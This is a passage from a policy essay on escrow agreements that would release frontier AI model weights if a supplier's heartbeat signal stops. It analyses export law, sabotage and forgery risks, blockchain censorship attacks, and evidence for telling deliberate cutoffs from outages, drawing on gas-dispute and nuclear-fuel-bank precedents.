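Handing over the key is harder to defend. Under a neighbouring rule, BIS requires the same permission to transfer a key as to transfer the technology it unlocks, if the person knows that an unlicensed release will follow. A supplier that distributed the shares years before any dispute could argue that it did not know this would happen. Key holders who sent their shares to the recipient after reading about the order could not. Another provision extends the licence requirement to any act that causes a release by using such a key, which would seem to include the recipient's own unlocking of the file.

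Under the regulations, complying with foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with American rules. If a Swiss court ordered a Swiss key holder to release its share, the holder would have to disobey either the court or the American rules.

Whether an order led to a release would depend largely on how far the US government could punish each key holder. A bank with a New York branch would probably refuse to send its share, and three refusals are enough to block the release. A foundation with no American staff, money or customers has less to fear. An order would therefore make the guarantee worthless if most holders are exposed to American law, while a hasty order like the one in June would wrongly release the weights if few of them are.

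A government that understood the switch might order the supplier to keep signing heartbeats while the service was off. It is doubtful that American law allows the government to compel a false statement of this kind, but test queries sent through the recipient's own accounts would show that the service was off.

The United States could remove much of the difficulty by licensing the release when the parties sign the agreement. The licence would help only if the Commerce Department couldn't withdraw it during a dispute, but Lutnick's second letter in June left the department free to do so. An act of Congress or a treaty would bind the department more firmly, though a later Congress could repeal either.

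Even after a lawful release, the recipient might have trouble finding chips. In November BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop customers from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The rule supports existing restrictions, so it matters most to recipients under American controls.

### A clause for lawful orders

Commercial contracts often excuse a company from doing what the law forbids. In an escrow agreement, such a clause would stop the timer whenever a lawful order caused the interruption. The supplier could send a different signed message stating that an order had suspended the service, and the key holders would wait.

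With this clause, no timer in the table would have released anything in June 2026. But the recipient would have lost its protection against the case it fears most, a cutoff by Washington. Washington would almost certainly cut off a country by an order, which would be lawful until a court ruled otherwise. The clause would mainly protect the recipient against a supplier that withdrew by choice, and the governments that went to Washington in June were not asking for protection from Anthropic.

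Without the clause, the supplier would have had to choose in June between signing false heartbeats and letting the timer deliver controlled technology to foreigners, with the threat of prosecution in the same letter. Few companies would sign an agreement that might force this choice on them, and an American court might refuse to enforce such an agreement.

One compromise is for the clause to excuse only orders that treat foreign and domestic customers alike. The June order's wording failed this test from the first day because it named foreign nationals. Its effect passed until 26 June, because Americans had also lost both models, and after that date it still passed for Fable 5 but failed for Mythos 5. The parties would need to specify whether the wording or the effect counts, and they could still end up disputing it.

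The clause could instead excuse only orders that a court has upheld. Microsoft's plan for its code repository also depends on a court. But the June order ended a week after Legion LegalTech filed its suit, so a ruling would have come far too late to guide the key holders.

A simpler compromise is to pause the timer during any order for a fixed period, say 60 days, after which it resumes. That is about three times as long as the June suspension. A hostile government could lift its order on day 59 and issue a new one the next morning, so the agreement should count all the days of suspension within a year toward the limit. The time limit seems the best of the three options because nobody has to judge a government's motives. It still would not make the release legal, so the supplier would also need the advance licence.

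### Cutoffs that no order required

A lawful-order clause covers only what an order requires, and companies often do more than that. Lawyers call it *over-compliance* when a company stops serving a customer because it is worried about legal risk, although no law clearly requires it to stop. Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy is a recent example. The European Union sanctioned Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

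The interruption lasted about eight days, long enough to set off a three-day or seven-day timer. The supplier cut service deliberately, but no government had explicitly ordered it to, and the sanctions came from neither the supplier's home state nor the recipient's. An agreement that made an exception only for American orders would have treated the interruption as the supplier's free choice and let the timer run.

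Amsterdam Trade Bank had less time than Nayara. On 6 April 2022 the United States sanctioned the bank and its Russian parent, Alfa-Bank. Other banks and technology suppliers, including Microsoft, stopped serving it, and on 22 April a Dutch court declared it bankrupt, although it hadn't run out of money. Cutting off the bank was closer to plain compliance with sanctions than cutting off Nayara, because the bank itself was on the American list. A recipient in that position would have been bankrupt before a three-week timer ran out. A two-week timer might have run out before the bankruptcy, but sanctions would have barred any American key holder from dealing with the recipient.

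Sometimes the parties can't agree on who ended the service. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, which leaves open who made the decision.

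Both versions could be accurate. If the court removed one official to protect everyone else's service, the supplier could truthfully sign a heartbeat confirming that it still served the court, even though the sanctioned official had lost access. An agreement would have to specify whether it guarantees service to the institution or to each of its users.

Sanctions can also block payment. If banks refuse to transfer the recipient's fees, the supplier may suspend the account, and the heartbeat stops even though both sides want the service to continue. Russia had a similar problem with its foreign debt in 2022. Payments on two dollar bonds were due on 4 April, but the US Treasury would not let American banks process them from Russia's frozen reserves. Russia paid in roubles instead, which the bonds did not allow. It then paid with other dollars in early May, just before a 30-day grace period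 ended.

Investors had bought credit-default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and a standing committee of banks and investment firms had to decide whether this was a default. On 1 June it ruled that Russia had failed to pay, because the late payment left out about $1.9 million in interest for the extra days. Under its rules, the committee considered whether the full sum had arrived, not whether Russia had been willing to pay or who had blocked the payment.

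The ruling came 58 days after the missed payment, which is longer than any timer in the table. The payout took even longer, because in June the Treasury barred Americans from buying Russian bonds, which delayed until September the auction that sets its size. American sanctions had thus helped to cause the default and then delayed the compensation for it. An order against an AI supplier could similarly trigger an escrow by stopping the heartbeat, then delay the release by stopping the key holders from acting. The agreement could at least address blocked fees by letting the recipient meet its obligation by paying into a frozen account.

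## Who would sabotage the heartbeat, and what protects it?

Outages and government orders stop heartbeats for reasons unrelated to the escrow, but a release-on-silence switch also gives anyone who wants the weights released a reason to stop them on purpose. They only have to keep valid heartbeats from reaching the key holders until the timeout expires. Knocking an ordinary AI service offline only disrupts it, but if the supplier has a switch, a long enough disruption also releases the weights.

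Inheritance has a milder version of this problem. Prost's protocol pays witnesses who report a death, and he warns that the fees must stay small enough not to tempt anyone to cause a death. In an escrow, the reward is the model, and the parties can't shrink it without weakening the guarantee.

Blocking a heartbeat is easier than forging one, because an attacker needs the supplier's private key only to forge it. Blocking also hides the attack from the key holders, so all seven would send their shares in good faith. Someone who bribed five of them could get the weights without touching the heartbeat, but those five would know they were breaking the agreement.

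### Who gains from silence

The recipient has the most direct motive, because it would receive the weights. It also controls some of the evidence, so it could withhold receipts, or cut its own connection to the supplier and report that the service had stopped.

A release would help a third state even if it did not receive the weights itself. The model would move from a company with years of practice in guarding it to a recipient that had just acquired it, so a state that could not break into the supplier might trigger a release and then steal the weights from the recipient. The resulting quarrel might also be enough for it, since the supplier and the recipient would each suspect the other. If the state had its own switch with the same supplier, attacking the supplier's heartbeat system would get it the weights directly.

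Criminals would also have to steal the model from the recipient, but they could make money without a release. They could block the heartbeats and demand payment to let them resume, and their bargaining position would improve as the timeout approached.

An insider at the supplier could stop the heartbeat by deliberately neglecting a routine task, such as renewing a certificate. The omission would look exactly like an ordinary mistake. The motive might be money, a grievance or a belief that the model should be public.

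AI has made intrusion cheap for every potential saboteur. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost was $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

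### Where the heartbeat is weakest

An attacker could interfere with the heartbeat message, the channel that carries it, the holders' clocks, the supplier's signing key or the key holders. Attacks closer to the supplier need to hit fewer targets. An attacker at the holders' end would have to isolate at least five institutions in different countries for the whole timeout, while one at the supplier's end could stop the heartbeat on all seven connections by disabling one signing machine.

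An attacker could also block the holders' daily challenge, so the supplier should be able to fetch it from any of the seven.

The holders' clocks share a similar weakness if they all take the time from the same public service. Each holder could compare several sources and refuse to act when the sources disagree. A refusal delays a release after a real cutoff, but the holders can correct that error.

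A stolen signing key lets an attacker forge heartbeats, but a false report of a theft can also do damage. If the holders responded to a false report by rejecting everything signed with the old key, they would reject genuine heartbeats. They do better to keep accepting the old key until the supplier has registered a new one, because a few days of possibly forged heartbeats can only postpone a release.

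An attacker gains little by bribing key holders to report that the heartbeat has stopped, because starting a release takes five false reports and five holders can already rebuild the key.

### Fomo3D and the crowded timer

In 2018 a player won a large prize in Fomo3D, a game that ran as a program on Ethereum, by keeping other players' purchases from reaching its timer. Players bought "keys" with ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and each purchase added 30 seconds to a countdown that began at 24 hours. When the countdown reached zero, the last buyer took the largest share of the pot. Each purchase by a rival therefore worked like a heartbeat, and the last buyer stood to win if the purchases stopped.

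On 22 August one Fomo3D player bought a key and then flooded Ethereum with pointless computations at very high fees. Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, and the computations filled these blocks. According to *The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack*, this held off rivals' purchases for 175 seconds, until the countdown ran out and the player won 10,469 ETH. Filling one block cost about 4 ETH. Vice reported that the game's developers estimated on its chat channel that the winner had spent 40 to 50 ETH, or $11,000 to $13,800, to win nearly $3 million.

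The attack almost failed. One rival offered a fee rate eleven times the attacker's and got a purchase into a block, but the purchase failed because the rival had allowed too little computation for it. The rival's next purchase arrived just after the countdown ended and only closed the round. A developer told Vice that the winner had spent days studying the automated programs that bought keys for other players, and had attacked when no human was playing. An escrow's heartbeat would also come from an automated program, and on most days nobody would be watching it. Two later rounds of Fomo3D ended with similar attacks.

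This evidence applies only to a switch that takes its heartbeats from a public blockchain, and three minutes is far shorter than any sensible timeout. At the same cost per block, crowding out a heartbeat for two weeks would have taken about 360,000 ETH, or roughly $100 million at the time. That might be less than a frontier model is worth, but the supplier would need to get only one small message through in those two weeks, and it could outbid the attacker if it noticed the attack. Since 2021 Ethereum has also raised its minimum fee automatically while blocks are full, which would make continuous crowding unaffordable within an hour.

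### Bribing validators to ignore one message

An attacker can keep out a single message without filling any blocks by bribing *validators* (called miners on Bitcoin), who choose which transactions go into each block. *Temporary Censorship Attacks in the Presence of Rational Miners* (Winzer, Herd and Faust, 2019) showed how a program on the blockchain could check the blocks and reward validators for leaving out a chosen transaction until a timeout passed.

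Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-HTLC*, examined a common contract with the same structure as a release-on-silence switch. Alice gets a sum of money if she publishes a secret before the timeout, and otherwise Bob gets it. If Alice publishes in time, Bob can still win by offering validators a large fee on his own claim, which they can accept only after the timeout. A validator who includes Alice's message destroys the chance of collecting that fee. Let f be the ordinary fee, a the fee Alice offers, and λ the smallest validator's share of block production. Bob's offer b is large enough when

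b > (a − f)/λ + f

Suppose the ordinary fee is $1, Alice offers $2 and the smallest validator produces 1% of blocks. Bob then needs to offer just over $101. The smallest validator has a 1% chance of producing the block that collects the bribe, so the extra $100 is worth $1 to it on average, the same as the extra dollar it would earn by including Alice's message now.

The formula for the bribe does not include the length of the timeout. Winzer and colleagues had calculated that the bribe needed to persuade validators regardless of what the others did would grow exponentially with the timeout. Tsabary and colleagues showed that a much smaller bribe is enough if all validators look ahead and expect one another to wait. They found a real contract in which a $2 bribe could have yielded $25,000. The standard Bitcoin software did not look ahead in this way at the time, but Tsabary and colleagues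 modified it to do so with about 150 lines of code. *Bribe & Fork*, by Avarikioti, Kędzior and colleagues, later cut the estimated cost of a related attack on a payment channel network to about $125.

Alice can defeat the bribe by raising her own fee, but the fee she needs rises with the value at stake. If someone would pay $1 billion for a release, the supplier would, by the same formula, have to offer about $10 million to get one heartbeat recorded.

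These results undermine one of Prost's recommendations. He advises a waiting period of weeks on the ground that censorship costs more the longer it lasts. If every validator looks ahead, that is false. It becomes true in effect if even a few simply take the best fee on offer, because any one of them will include the heartbeat when its turn comes. If such validators produce 2% of blocks, the chance that none of them gets a turn in 144 blocks, about a day on Bitcoin, is

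0.98¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05

Over two weeks the chance is practically zero. In *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains*, Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues (2025) use the same 2% as an estimate for Bitcoin and calculate that a 144-block timeout withstands any bribe below 36 times the fee on the targeted message. They also describe conditions in which timeouts are safer on Bitcoin, where nobody knows who will produce the next block, than on Ethereum, where the schedule of block producers is public.

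Unlike Bob, who pays his bribe out of the money he wins, someone attacking a weights escrow would need separate funds, because nobody can pay a validator with a share of model weights that only the recipient can decrypt. A state would have those funds, but most criminals would not.

Tsabary and colleagues propose a contract that punishes bribery. If Bob contests a valid claim, the validators can confiscate the disputed money and an additional deposit he has made. *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) describes a weakness in this defence called *reverse bribery*, in which the validators approach Bob first and offer to split the gains. An escrow could hardly copy the defence, because nobody can confiscate weights after a release and few recipients could leave a cash deposit of comparable value.

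A simpler answer is to send heartbeats directly to the key holders and use the blockchain only as a log. Someone who bribed validators could then leave gaps in the log, but the key holders' timers would keep resetting.

### Prost's two protocols

Prost first designed a cryptocurrency inheritance protocol that relied on silence alone, then revised it in November 2026 to require more than silence.

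In the 2022 original, the owner holds the inheritance in a secret account and sets up a public account under their own name. After the owner's death, witnesses pay money into the public account. When the total reaches a threshold, the deliberation period begins. If any money moves from the secret account during that time, the network treats the owner as alive, and the owner can take what the witnesses paid in. Otherwise, the registrars decrypt the will and the network treats the owner as dead.

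Starting the process takes money, but it then finishes unless the owner responds. A rich witness could raise a false alarm alone, and Prost conceded that this might be dangerous if the owner was too ill to respond. Responding would not help if someone bribed validators to leave out the owner's transaction.

In the revised protocol, the key to the will combines the registrars' shared secret, S, with the reading from the custodians' physical object, R, and a label for the case, id:

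K = KDF(S ‖ R ‖ id)

KDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and the vertical bars mean that its inputs are joined. A signature from the public account now serves as proof of life. If none appears during the deliberation period, the registrars publish their shares of S. One of the custodians must then read the object, calculate K and publish it, and the network compares the hash of K with the one the owner recorded at the start. The custodians have much longer than the deliberation period to do this. If none of them acts, the process ends and the witnesses get their money back, minus a fee.

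The owner therefore keeps the estate if a false alarm goes unanswered, even after spending the whole deliberation period in hospital. Owners also no longer have to watch the blockchain constantly, a requirement Prost considers the main drawback of dead-man switches. A saboteur would have to keep the owner from responding and also find a custodian willing to confirm a death that had not happened.

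The most serious remaining danger is a custodian who profits from the release. An heir who kept one of the objects could pay validators to suppress the owner's proof of life and then confirm the death themselves. Prost says the revised protocol only partly resists this kind of censorship. He recommends choosing custodians who have no interest in the estate and, for large estates, requiring several of them to confirm the death. He also says that his security arguments are informal, and nobody has yet built the physical object.

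The order of the steps would create another danger in a weights escrow. After a false alarm that no custodian confirms, S is already public, so a single custodian can work out K. In an inheritance, knowing K would reveal only which account belonged to the owner, because heirs can claim nothing until the network recognises the death. But an escrow's recipient already has the encrypted weights, and the supplier can't change the key on a file the recipient holds. One corrupt custodian could unlock the model years after the false alarm. An escrow should therefore reverse the order, so that the key holders release nothing until someone has confirmed the cutoff.

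### Forged heartbeats

In the reverse attack, someone keeps sending valid-looking heartbeats after a real cutoff, so the recipient gets neither the service nor the weights. The supplier could do this by signing false heartbeats with its own key. So could anyone else with access to the key, such as a rival of the recipient, an insider, or a government that had seized the signing machine.

Prost describes the equivalent in inheritance, where someone who steals the key that proves the owner is alive can stop the process each time witnesses report the death, and keep the witnesses' money. He suggests that the owner derive this key from the physical object when needed, so that no computer stores it. A separate route to the inheritance that opens after a long period of inactivity would limit the damage. He also points out that no design can stop an owner from giving the key to an accomplice. Similarly,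 a supplier could give its signing key to its government.

A forged heartbeat is harder to sustain than a silenced one. The forger has to keep sending it for as long as the service is cut off, while the recipient knows from the first day that the service has stopped and can complain. If the key holders discover the fraud after two months, they can still release the weights. A saboteur who silences the heartbeat has to succeed for only one timeout, and nobody can reverse the release that follows.

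Some protections against forgery make the heartbeat easier to stop. If every heartbeat needs signatures from both the supplier and the independent tester, a forger must obtain two keys, but a saboteur can stop the heartbeat by disabling either signer. If one signature is enough, the saboteur must disable both signers, but the forger needs only one key. With three signers, any two of whom can produce a valid heartbeat, the saboteur must disable two signers and the forger must obtain two keys. The recipient should not be one of the three, because it could withhold its own signature and stop the heartbeat by disabling one other signer.

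### Which defences stop which attackers?

The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has attacked a real switch of this kind. "Custodians" here means the key holders and anyone who must confirm a cutoff.

| Attacker | Longer timeout | Several channels | Disinterested custodians | Positive confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient faking a cutoff | Some help, as it must do without the model for longer | Strong if it can't block every route | Strong | Strong |
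| Third state | Some help, as the supplier has longer to make repairs | Strong, except against an attack on the signing machine | Weak if the state can coerce them | Strong unless the state controls those who confirm |
| Thief or extortionist | Strong | Strong, with the same exception | Some help against bribes | Strong |
| Insider at the supplier | Strong if someone else checks that heartbeats arrive | Weak if the insider manages them all | Little effect | Strong |
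| Forger of heartbeats | No help | Harmful if any one channel is enough | Little effect | No help unless it can overrule a heartbeat |

To protect against a recipient that cuts its own connection, the supplier could offer a second route that the recipient can't block. If the tester can use the recipient's accounts from a neutral country, the supplier is probably still providing the service. But a supplier could exploit this test by blocking only the recipient's territory. So the second route, perhaps a satellite link, would need enough capacity to carry the recipient's essential work, not just a few test queries.

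Several channels also offer less protection if they all depend on one signing machine. The supplier needs signing machines at separate sites, run by different staff, so that an intruder at one site or one negligent employee can't stop every heartbeat.

Positive confirmation is the only defence in the table that works against all four attackers who want silence, because silence alone no longer triggers a release. It also weakens extortion, since a criminal can no longer threaten that the timer will release the weights by itself. But if a release requires both silence and confirmation, a forger can still block it by keeping the heartbeats going. To prevent this, the confirming body would need the power to investigate a complaint and declare a cutoff while heartbeats were still arriving. That power would make the body a more attractive target for corruption, because whoever controlled it could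 ask the key holders for their shares without first silencing the heartbeat.

Disinterested custodians are harder to find for model weights than for an estate, where it is usually enough that the custodian is not an heir. A bank in a neutral country has no claim to the weights, but its government might want to use the model or might hold a switch with the same supplier. In the second case, one outage would release both copies, so the bank would be judging an outage from which its own country would gain. The agreement could exclude key holders and confirmers from any country with a claim on the same model, but that would become difficult if many countries obtained switches, because few neutral countries would remain.

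## How can a real cutoff be told from a technical failure?

Positive confirmation protects the weights only if the people confirming a cutoff can find out why the service stopped. Silence shows only that something has been lost, and even an accrual detector's score doesn't indicate the cause or anyone's intentions. A panel deciding whether a cutoff was real would need other evidence, most of which the supplier controls.

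### Five signs, and how a supplier could fake them

The panel would probably look first at who else has lost the service. If customers in the supplier's own country still have the model, the cause is not a general outage but either a regional fault or a deliberate block. Test queries from the recipient's accounts in a neutral country help to tell those two apart. The supplier could imitate an outage by switching off some other customers as well, but few companies would bear the lost revenue for weeks, so this sign is the hardest to fake. It can still mislead when nobody is faking an outage, because a deliberate cutoff can also affect domestic customers, as in June 2026, when a government order took the models away from Americans too.

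A written order is the most direct evidence of a cutoff, but a government could forbid the supplier to mention it. The supplier might then publish an incident report about an invented fault. Honest reports contain details that outsiders can check, such as the minute at which each region lost service. A real but minor fault makes a better cover story, because only the claim that it caused the interruption is false.

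Outages cost money, so an honest supplier hurries to repair them. The panel could look for signs of repair, such as work orders and a partial return of service. But a dishonest supplier could stage a slow repair, for instance by ordering a part that takes six months to arrive. Contractors are better witnesses than the supplier's staff because they know whether they have been hired to do the work.

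An offer of substitute access also suggests good faith. If a fire destroys one data centre, the supplier may be able to serve the recipient from another or lend it an older model. But a supplier could offer a substitute with a tenth of the capacity, or on terms the recipient is sure to refuse. And an honest supplier may have nothing to offer, because spare computing power for frontier models is scarce.

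An honest supplier may refuse inspectors, even though refusing looks bad, because a visitor who learns how its data centres work might help someone steal the weights. The agreement should therefore name and vet the inspectors before any dispute begins. A dishonest supplier could let inspectors in but show them running servers instead of the record of who changed the access rules.

### How much the signs prove together

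Bayes' rule combines such signs into a probability. The panel starts with the odds, before any investigation, that an interruption is a real cutoff. For each sign it observes, it then multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often that sign appears after a real cutoff than after a technical failure. The inputs here are invented, because nobody has records of enough AI cutoffs to estimate them.

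| Sign | Appears after real cutoffs | Appears after technical failures | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others still have service | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| No repair visible | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Inspectors refused | 50% | 10% | 5 |

Suppose that 2% of the interruptions that reach the panel are real cutoffs, so the starting odds are 2 to 98. The first sign alone raises the probability to only 29%. If the panel observes all three, the odds become

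(2/98) × 20 × 4 × 5 ≈ 8.2

which is a probability of about 89%.

This multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. Among technical failures, for example, suppliers that refuse inspectors must be no more likely than others to have no visible repair. That is doubtful, because the inspectors are the people who would have seen the repair. If every supplier that turns them away also hides its repair work, the last two signs appear together after 50% of cutoffs and 10% of failures. The pair is then worth 5, no more than the refusal alone:

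(2/98) × 20 × 5 ≈ 2.0

The probability that the cutoff is real falls to about 67%. A panel that released the weights at 89% would do so falsely about one time in nine, compared with about one time in three at 67%, even though the observations are the same.

This kind of overlap is likely whenever one decision produces several signs. For example, a supplier's lawyers might tell staff to say nothing to anyone. There would then be no incident report, no visible repair and no access for inspectors. An innocent company worried about lawsuits might well give that instruction.

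The result also depends on the starting probability. Ordinary outages usually end within a day, so 2% may be too low for an interruption that has lasted weeks. If 10% of the cases before the panel were real cutoffs, the two answers would be 98% and 92%, and wrongly assuming independence would do less harm.

If suppliers can fake a sign, both its presence and its absence become weaker evidence. In the table, a repair is visible after 40% of cutoffs and 85% of failures, so seeing one roughly halves the odds of a cutoff. If suppliers learned to stage repairs, and one was visible after 80% of cutoffs, seeing a repair or not seeing one would hardly change the odds. The panel should therefore rely most on evidence that the supplier cannot easily produce, such as whether other customers still have service and what contractors testify.

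### January 2009: the gas that stopped at the border

Two disputes over Russian gas show how such evidence works when each side blames the other. They are only analogies, and gas flow is much easier to measure than the quality of an AI model.

Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, warned in December 2008 that it would stop supplying Ukraine on 1 January unless Ukraine settled its debts and signed a new contract. It did, and nobody doubted that the cutoff was deliberate. But the two countries disputed why the gas that crossed Ukraine on its way to the European Union stopped completely on the night of 6 January. Russia accused Ukraine of closing the pipelines, and Ukraine accused Russia of sending no gas. According to the European Commission's *The January 2009 Gas Supply Disruption to the EU* (2009), member states lost a fifth of their gas supplies during a cold spell. The Commission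 also found that poor information about how much gas was in the system had been a major barrier to deciding how to respond.

The parties agreed to send monitors. Gazprom's *Terms of reference for the monitoring of the transit of natural gas* lists five metering stations in Ukraine and five in Russia, provides for "complete and unrestricted access", and requires the monitors to send readings to Brussels, Moscow and Kyiv in real time. Agreeing on this took five days of a two-week cutoff. Stern, Pirani and Yafimava recount in *The Russo-Ukrainian Gas Dispute of January 2009* (2009) that one day was lost over a handwritten note that the Ukrainian prime minister, Yulia Timoshenko, had added to her signature. The note referred to a declaration blaming Russia, and everyone had to sign again without the note.

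On the morning of 13 January, Gazprom resumed pumping gas, but only through the Sudzha station and at about a quarter of the usual volume. Almost no gas reached the EU. A Gazprom spokesman said the taps on the Ukrainian side were closed, while Ukraine told the monitors about "technical difficulties" and low pressure, according to PBS NewsHour's *Russia, Ukraine Trade Blame Over Gas Shipments* (2009).

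The monitors' readings showed that little or no gas was flowing towards Europe, but not why. Gazprom's *Reports by international monitors confirm Ukraine has blocked transit of Russian gas* cites hourly reports signed by observers from Gazprom and European companies. The reports recorded a pressure of 70 atmospheres at Sudzha, where the gas enters Ukraine, and no flow towards Europe. Gazprom took this as proof of a blockade. In *Back To Square One In Russian-Ukrainian Gas Dispute* (Lobjakas, 2009), the Commission's spokeswoman agreed that little or no gas was flowing but said the Commission was not "jumping to conclusions" about the reason.

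Caution was sensible, because the obstacle was both technical and deliberate. After Russian deliveries stopped, Ukraine's gas company, Naftogaz, reversed the flow in its pipelines to carry gas from stores in the west to cities in the south and east. To accept gas through Sudzha alone, it would have had to reverse the flow again and cut off large eastern cities. Stern and colleagues find it hard to believe that engineers improvised the reversal of one of the world's largest gas networks, and infer that Naftogaz had prepared for a shutdown, whichever side caused it.

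An AI supplier could create a similar obstacle by giving the recipient's chips to domestic customers during a dispute, and then truthfully say it had no capacity left. A panel that asked only whether the obstacle was real would classify this as a technical failure, so panels must also ask who created the obstacle and when.

A metering station shows how much gas passes, but the control-room records at the dispatching centre show who ordered a valve shut. Accounts conflict on whether EU monitors had access to these centres in January 2009. The European Commission's *The EU gas observation mission, already deployed on the ground* (2009) stated on 11 January that a team had entered the main centre in Kyiv. The next day, the head of the monitoring team said it had all the information it needed in both capitals, according to The Moscow Times' *Gas Supplies Fail to Resume to EU*. On 13 January,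 however, the Commission's energy spokesman complained that neither company was letting observers into its control rooms. A week later, the Commission said that both had admitted them. Perhaps access changed, or the officials meant different rooms.

For an AI service, test queries correspond to the metering stations, and the supplier's internal records of who changed which customer's access correspond to the control room. If an agreement gives inspectors only test queries, they can establish that service has stopped but not why.

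Gas flowed again on 20 January, the day after the two companies signed new ten-year contracts. The Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, said the monitoring was vital for building confidence but had not been enough. A week earlier, the energy analyst Ed Chow had called the monitors useful window dressing that let both sides back down.

### Nord Stream 1: a real leak and a doubtful excuse

In 2022 Gazprom gave a technical reason each time it cut the gas it sent to Germany through Nord Stream 1, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea. In June it cut the flow from a planned 167 million cubic metres a day to 100 million and then to 67 million. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Gazprom stops another Nord Stream turbine* (2022) reports that Gazprom blamed the German company Siemens for failing to return repaired turbines on time. DW's *Gazprom does not guarantee Nord Stream pipeline will work* (2022) reports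 that in July Gazprom complained that it had no document allowing one of the turbines to leave Canada.

The flow stopped entirely for three days of maintenance at the end of August. It was due to resume early on 3 September, but the evening before, Gazprom announced that an inspection had found an oil leak in the last working turbine at the Portovaya compressor station. The evidence for a technical failure was better than in 2009. According to TimesLIVE's *Gazprom Nord Stream 1 gas to stay shut until fault fixed* (2022), Gazprom had inspected the turbine with Siemens Energy, which maintained it, and Gazprom said Siemens staff had also signed the leak report.

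Siemens Energy did not deny the leak, but said that such a leak would not normally stop a turbine, that workers could seal it on site, and that other turbines were available. It also said nobody had commissioned it to do the repair. Germany's network regulator, quoted by RFE/RL, agreed that the defects were no reason to stop operating. Gazprom maintained that only a specialised workshop could do the repair. By 5 September it was also arguing that the station had become a hazardous facility it could not legally run, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gazprom off line Nord Stream compressor station now deemed hazardous* (2022). The next day Malay Mail (2022) carried an interview in which Gazprom's deputy chief executive, Vitaly Markelov, said the gas would return only after Siemens had repaired the equipment.

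Two of the five signs, an incident report and a joint inspection, pointed to a technical failure. The other evidence pointed to a cutoff, because spare turbines stood unused and the company that would have done the repair had no order for it. None of the witnesses was neutral. Siemens had its reputation to defend, since Gazprom had been blaming it for months, and the regulator belonged to the government losing the gas. But a panel with the power to demand documents could have established within a day whether a repair order existed.

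A deliberate cutoff seems much more likely than a technical failure, but it has not been proven. Explosions wrecked the pipeline on 26 September, so nobody could find out whether a repaired turbine would have restored the flow.

The gradual reductions would also cause trouble for an escrow. After the first cut, 60% of the planned gas arrived, and after the second, 40%. Neither cut would have released the weights if the limit were loose enough to avoid accidental triggers. A supplier that wanted to keep its weights locked could reduce service the same way, blaming a new fault for each cut.

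### How software escrow handles objections

Companies that buy important software often have an agent hold the source code, the human-readable form of the program, in case the supplier stops maintaining it. Law Insider, a library of contract clauses, reproduces the release procedure from the software company Vignette's agreements. The customer files a claim, and the agent mails it to the supplier. The supplier then has "ten business days" to send *contrary instructions*, a written statement that the condition for release "has not occurred or has been cured".

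If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree, their dispute procedure produces a decision, or a court issues an order. If the supplier does not answer, the agent usually releases the code under such contracts.

Nobody has to show why the supplier stopped performing. The standard contract of another escrow agent, SourceFile (2000), permits a claim over any event that shows "inability or unwillingness" to meet the supplier's obligations, so a burnt-out data centre and a political embargo would both qualify. This is reasonable for source code, because the customer is usually already running the program and a mistaken release does the supplier relatively little harm. For frontier weights, the same rule would make every long technical failure grounds for a valid claim.

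The rule on objections has the opposite fault. A supplier can delay a release until arbitration ends by writing a single letter, with no evidence required. A supplier that had cut off a country on its own government's orders would certainly write one.

Software escrow is an ordinary commercial service, and its long use shows that companies will sign such terms. It is hard to tell how often the terms produce the right result, because there appears to be no public count of how many claims have led to a release or how many suppliers have objected.

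### What counts as a disruption of uranium supply

Governments faced a closer equivalent of the AI problem with nuclear fuel. Most reactor fuel is made from *low-enriched uranium*, and a country that buys it abroad may fear that its supplier will stop deliveries for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, now controls a reserve of 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan for such cases.

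The 2009 proposal for this nuclear fuel bank would have covered only disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations" and left the IAEA's director general to judge whether a case qualified. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former deputy director general of the agency, doubted that the director general could make that judgement. He pointed out that the agency does not know what commercial fuel contracts contain and has no competence to say who broke one. Such contracts usually leave that decision to three arbitrators, who can take months or years.

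The current criteria hardly cover the cause of a supply cutoff. According to the IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank*, supply to a power plant must be disrupted "due to exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer", and the country must be unable to obtain uranium from the market, another state or any other source. The remaining criteria concern *safeguards*, the inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the latest annual report must have found no diversion, and the IAEA's board must have no open safeguards question about the country. The director general decides whether a request qualifies, and the country pays the full cost of restocking the bank.

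A separate reserve at Angarsk in Russia kept the older test but made it easier to pass. UNIDIR's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023) explains that the disruption must still have no technical or commercial cause. However, the IAEA would consider a claim on *prima facie* evidence, which is sufficient unless someone rebuts it, provided that there is "no clear information to the contrary". The director general can order a delivery without asking the board. UNIDIR considers this a key part of the guarantee, because the states that stopped the original supply for political reasons may sit on the board. Deliveries need Russian export permits, which Russia has promised to issue, so the reserve would be of little use to a country that Russia itself had cut off.

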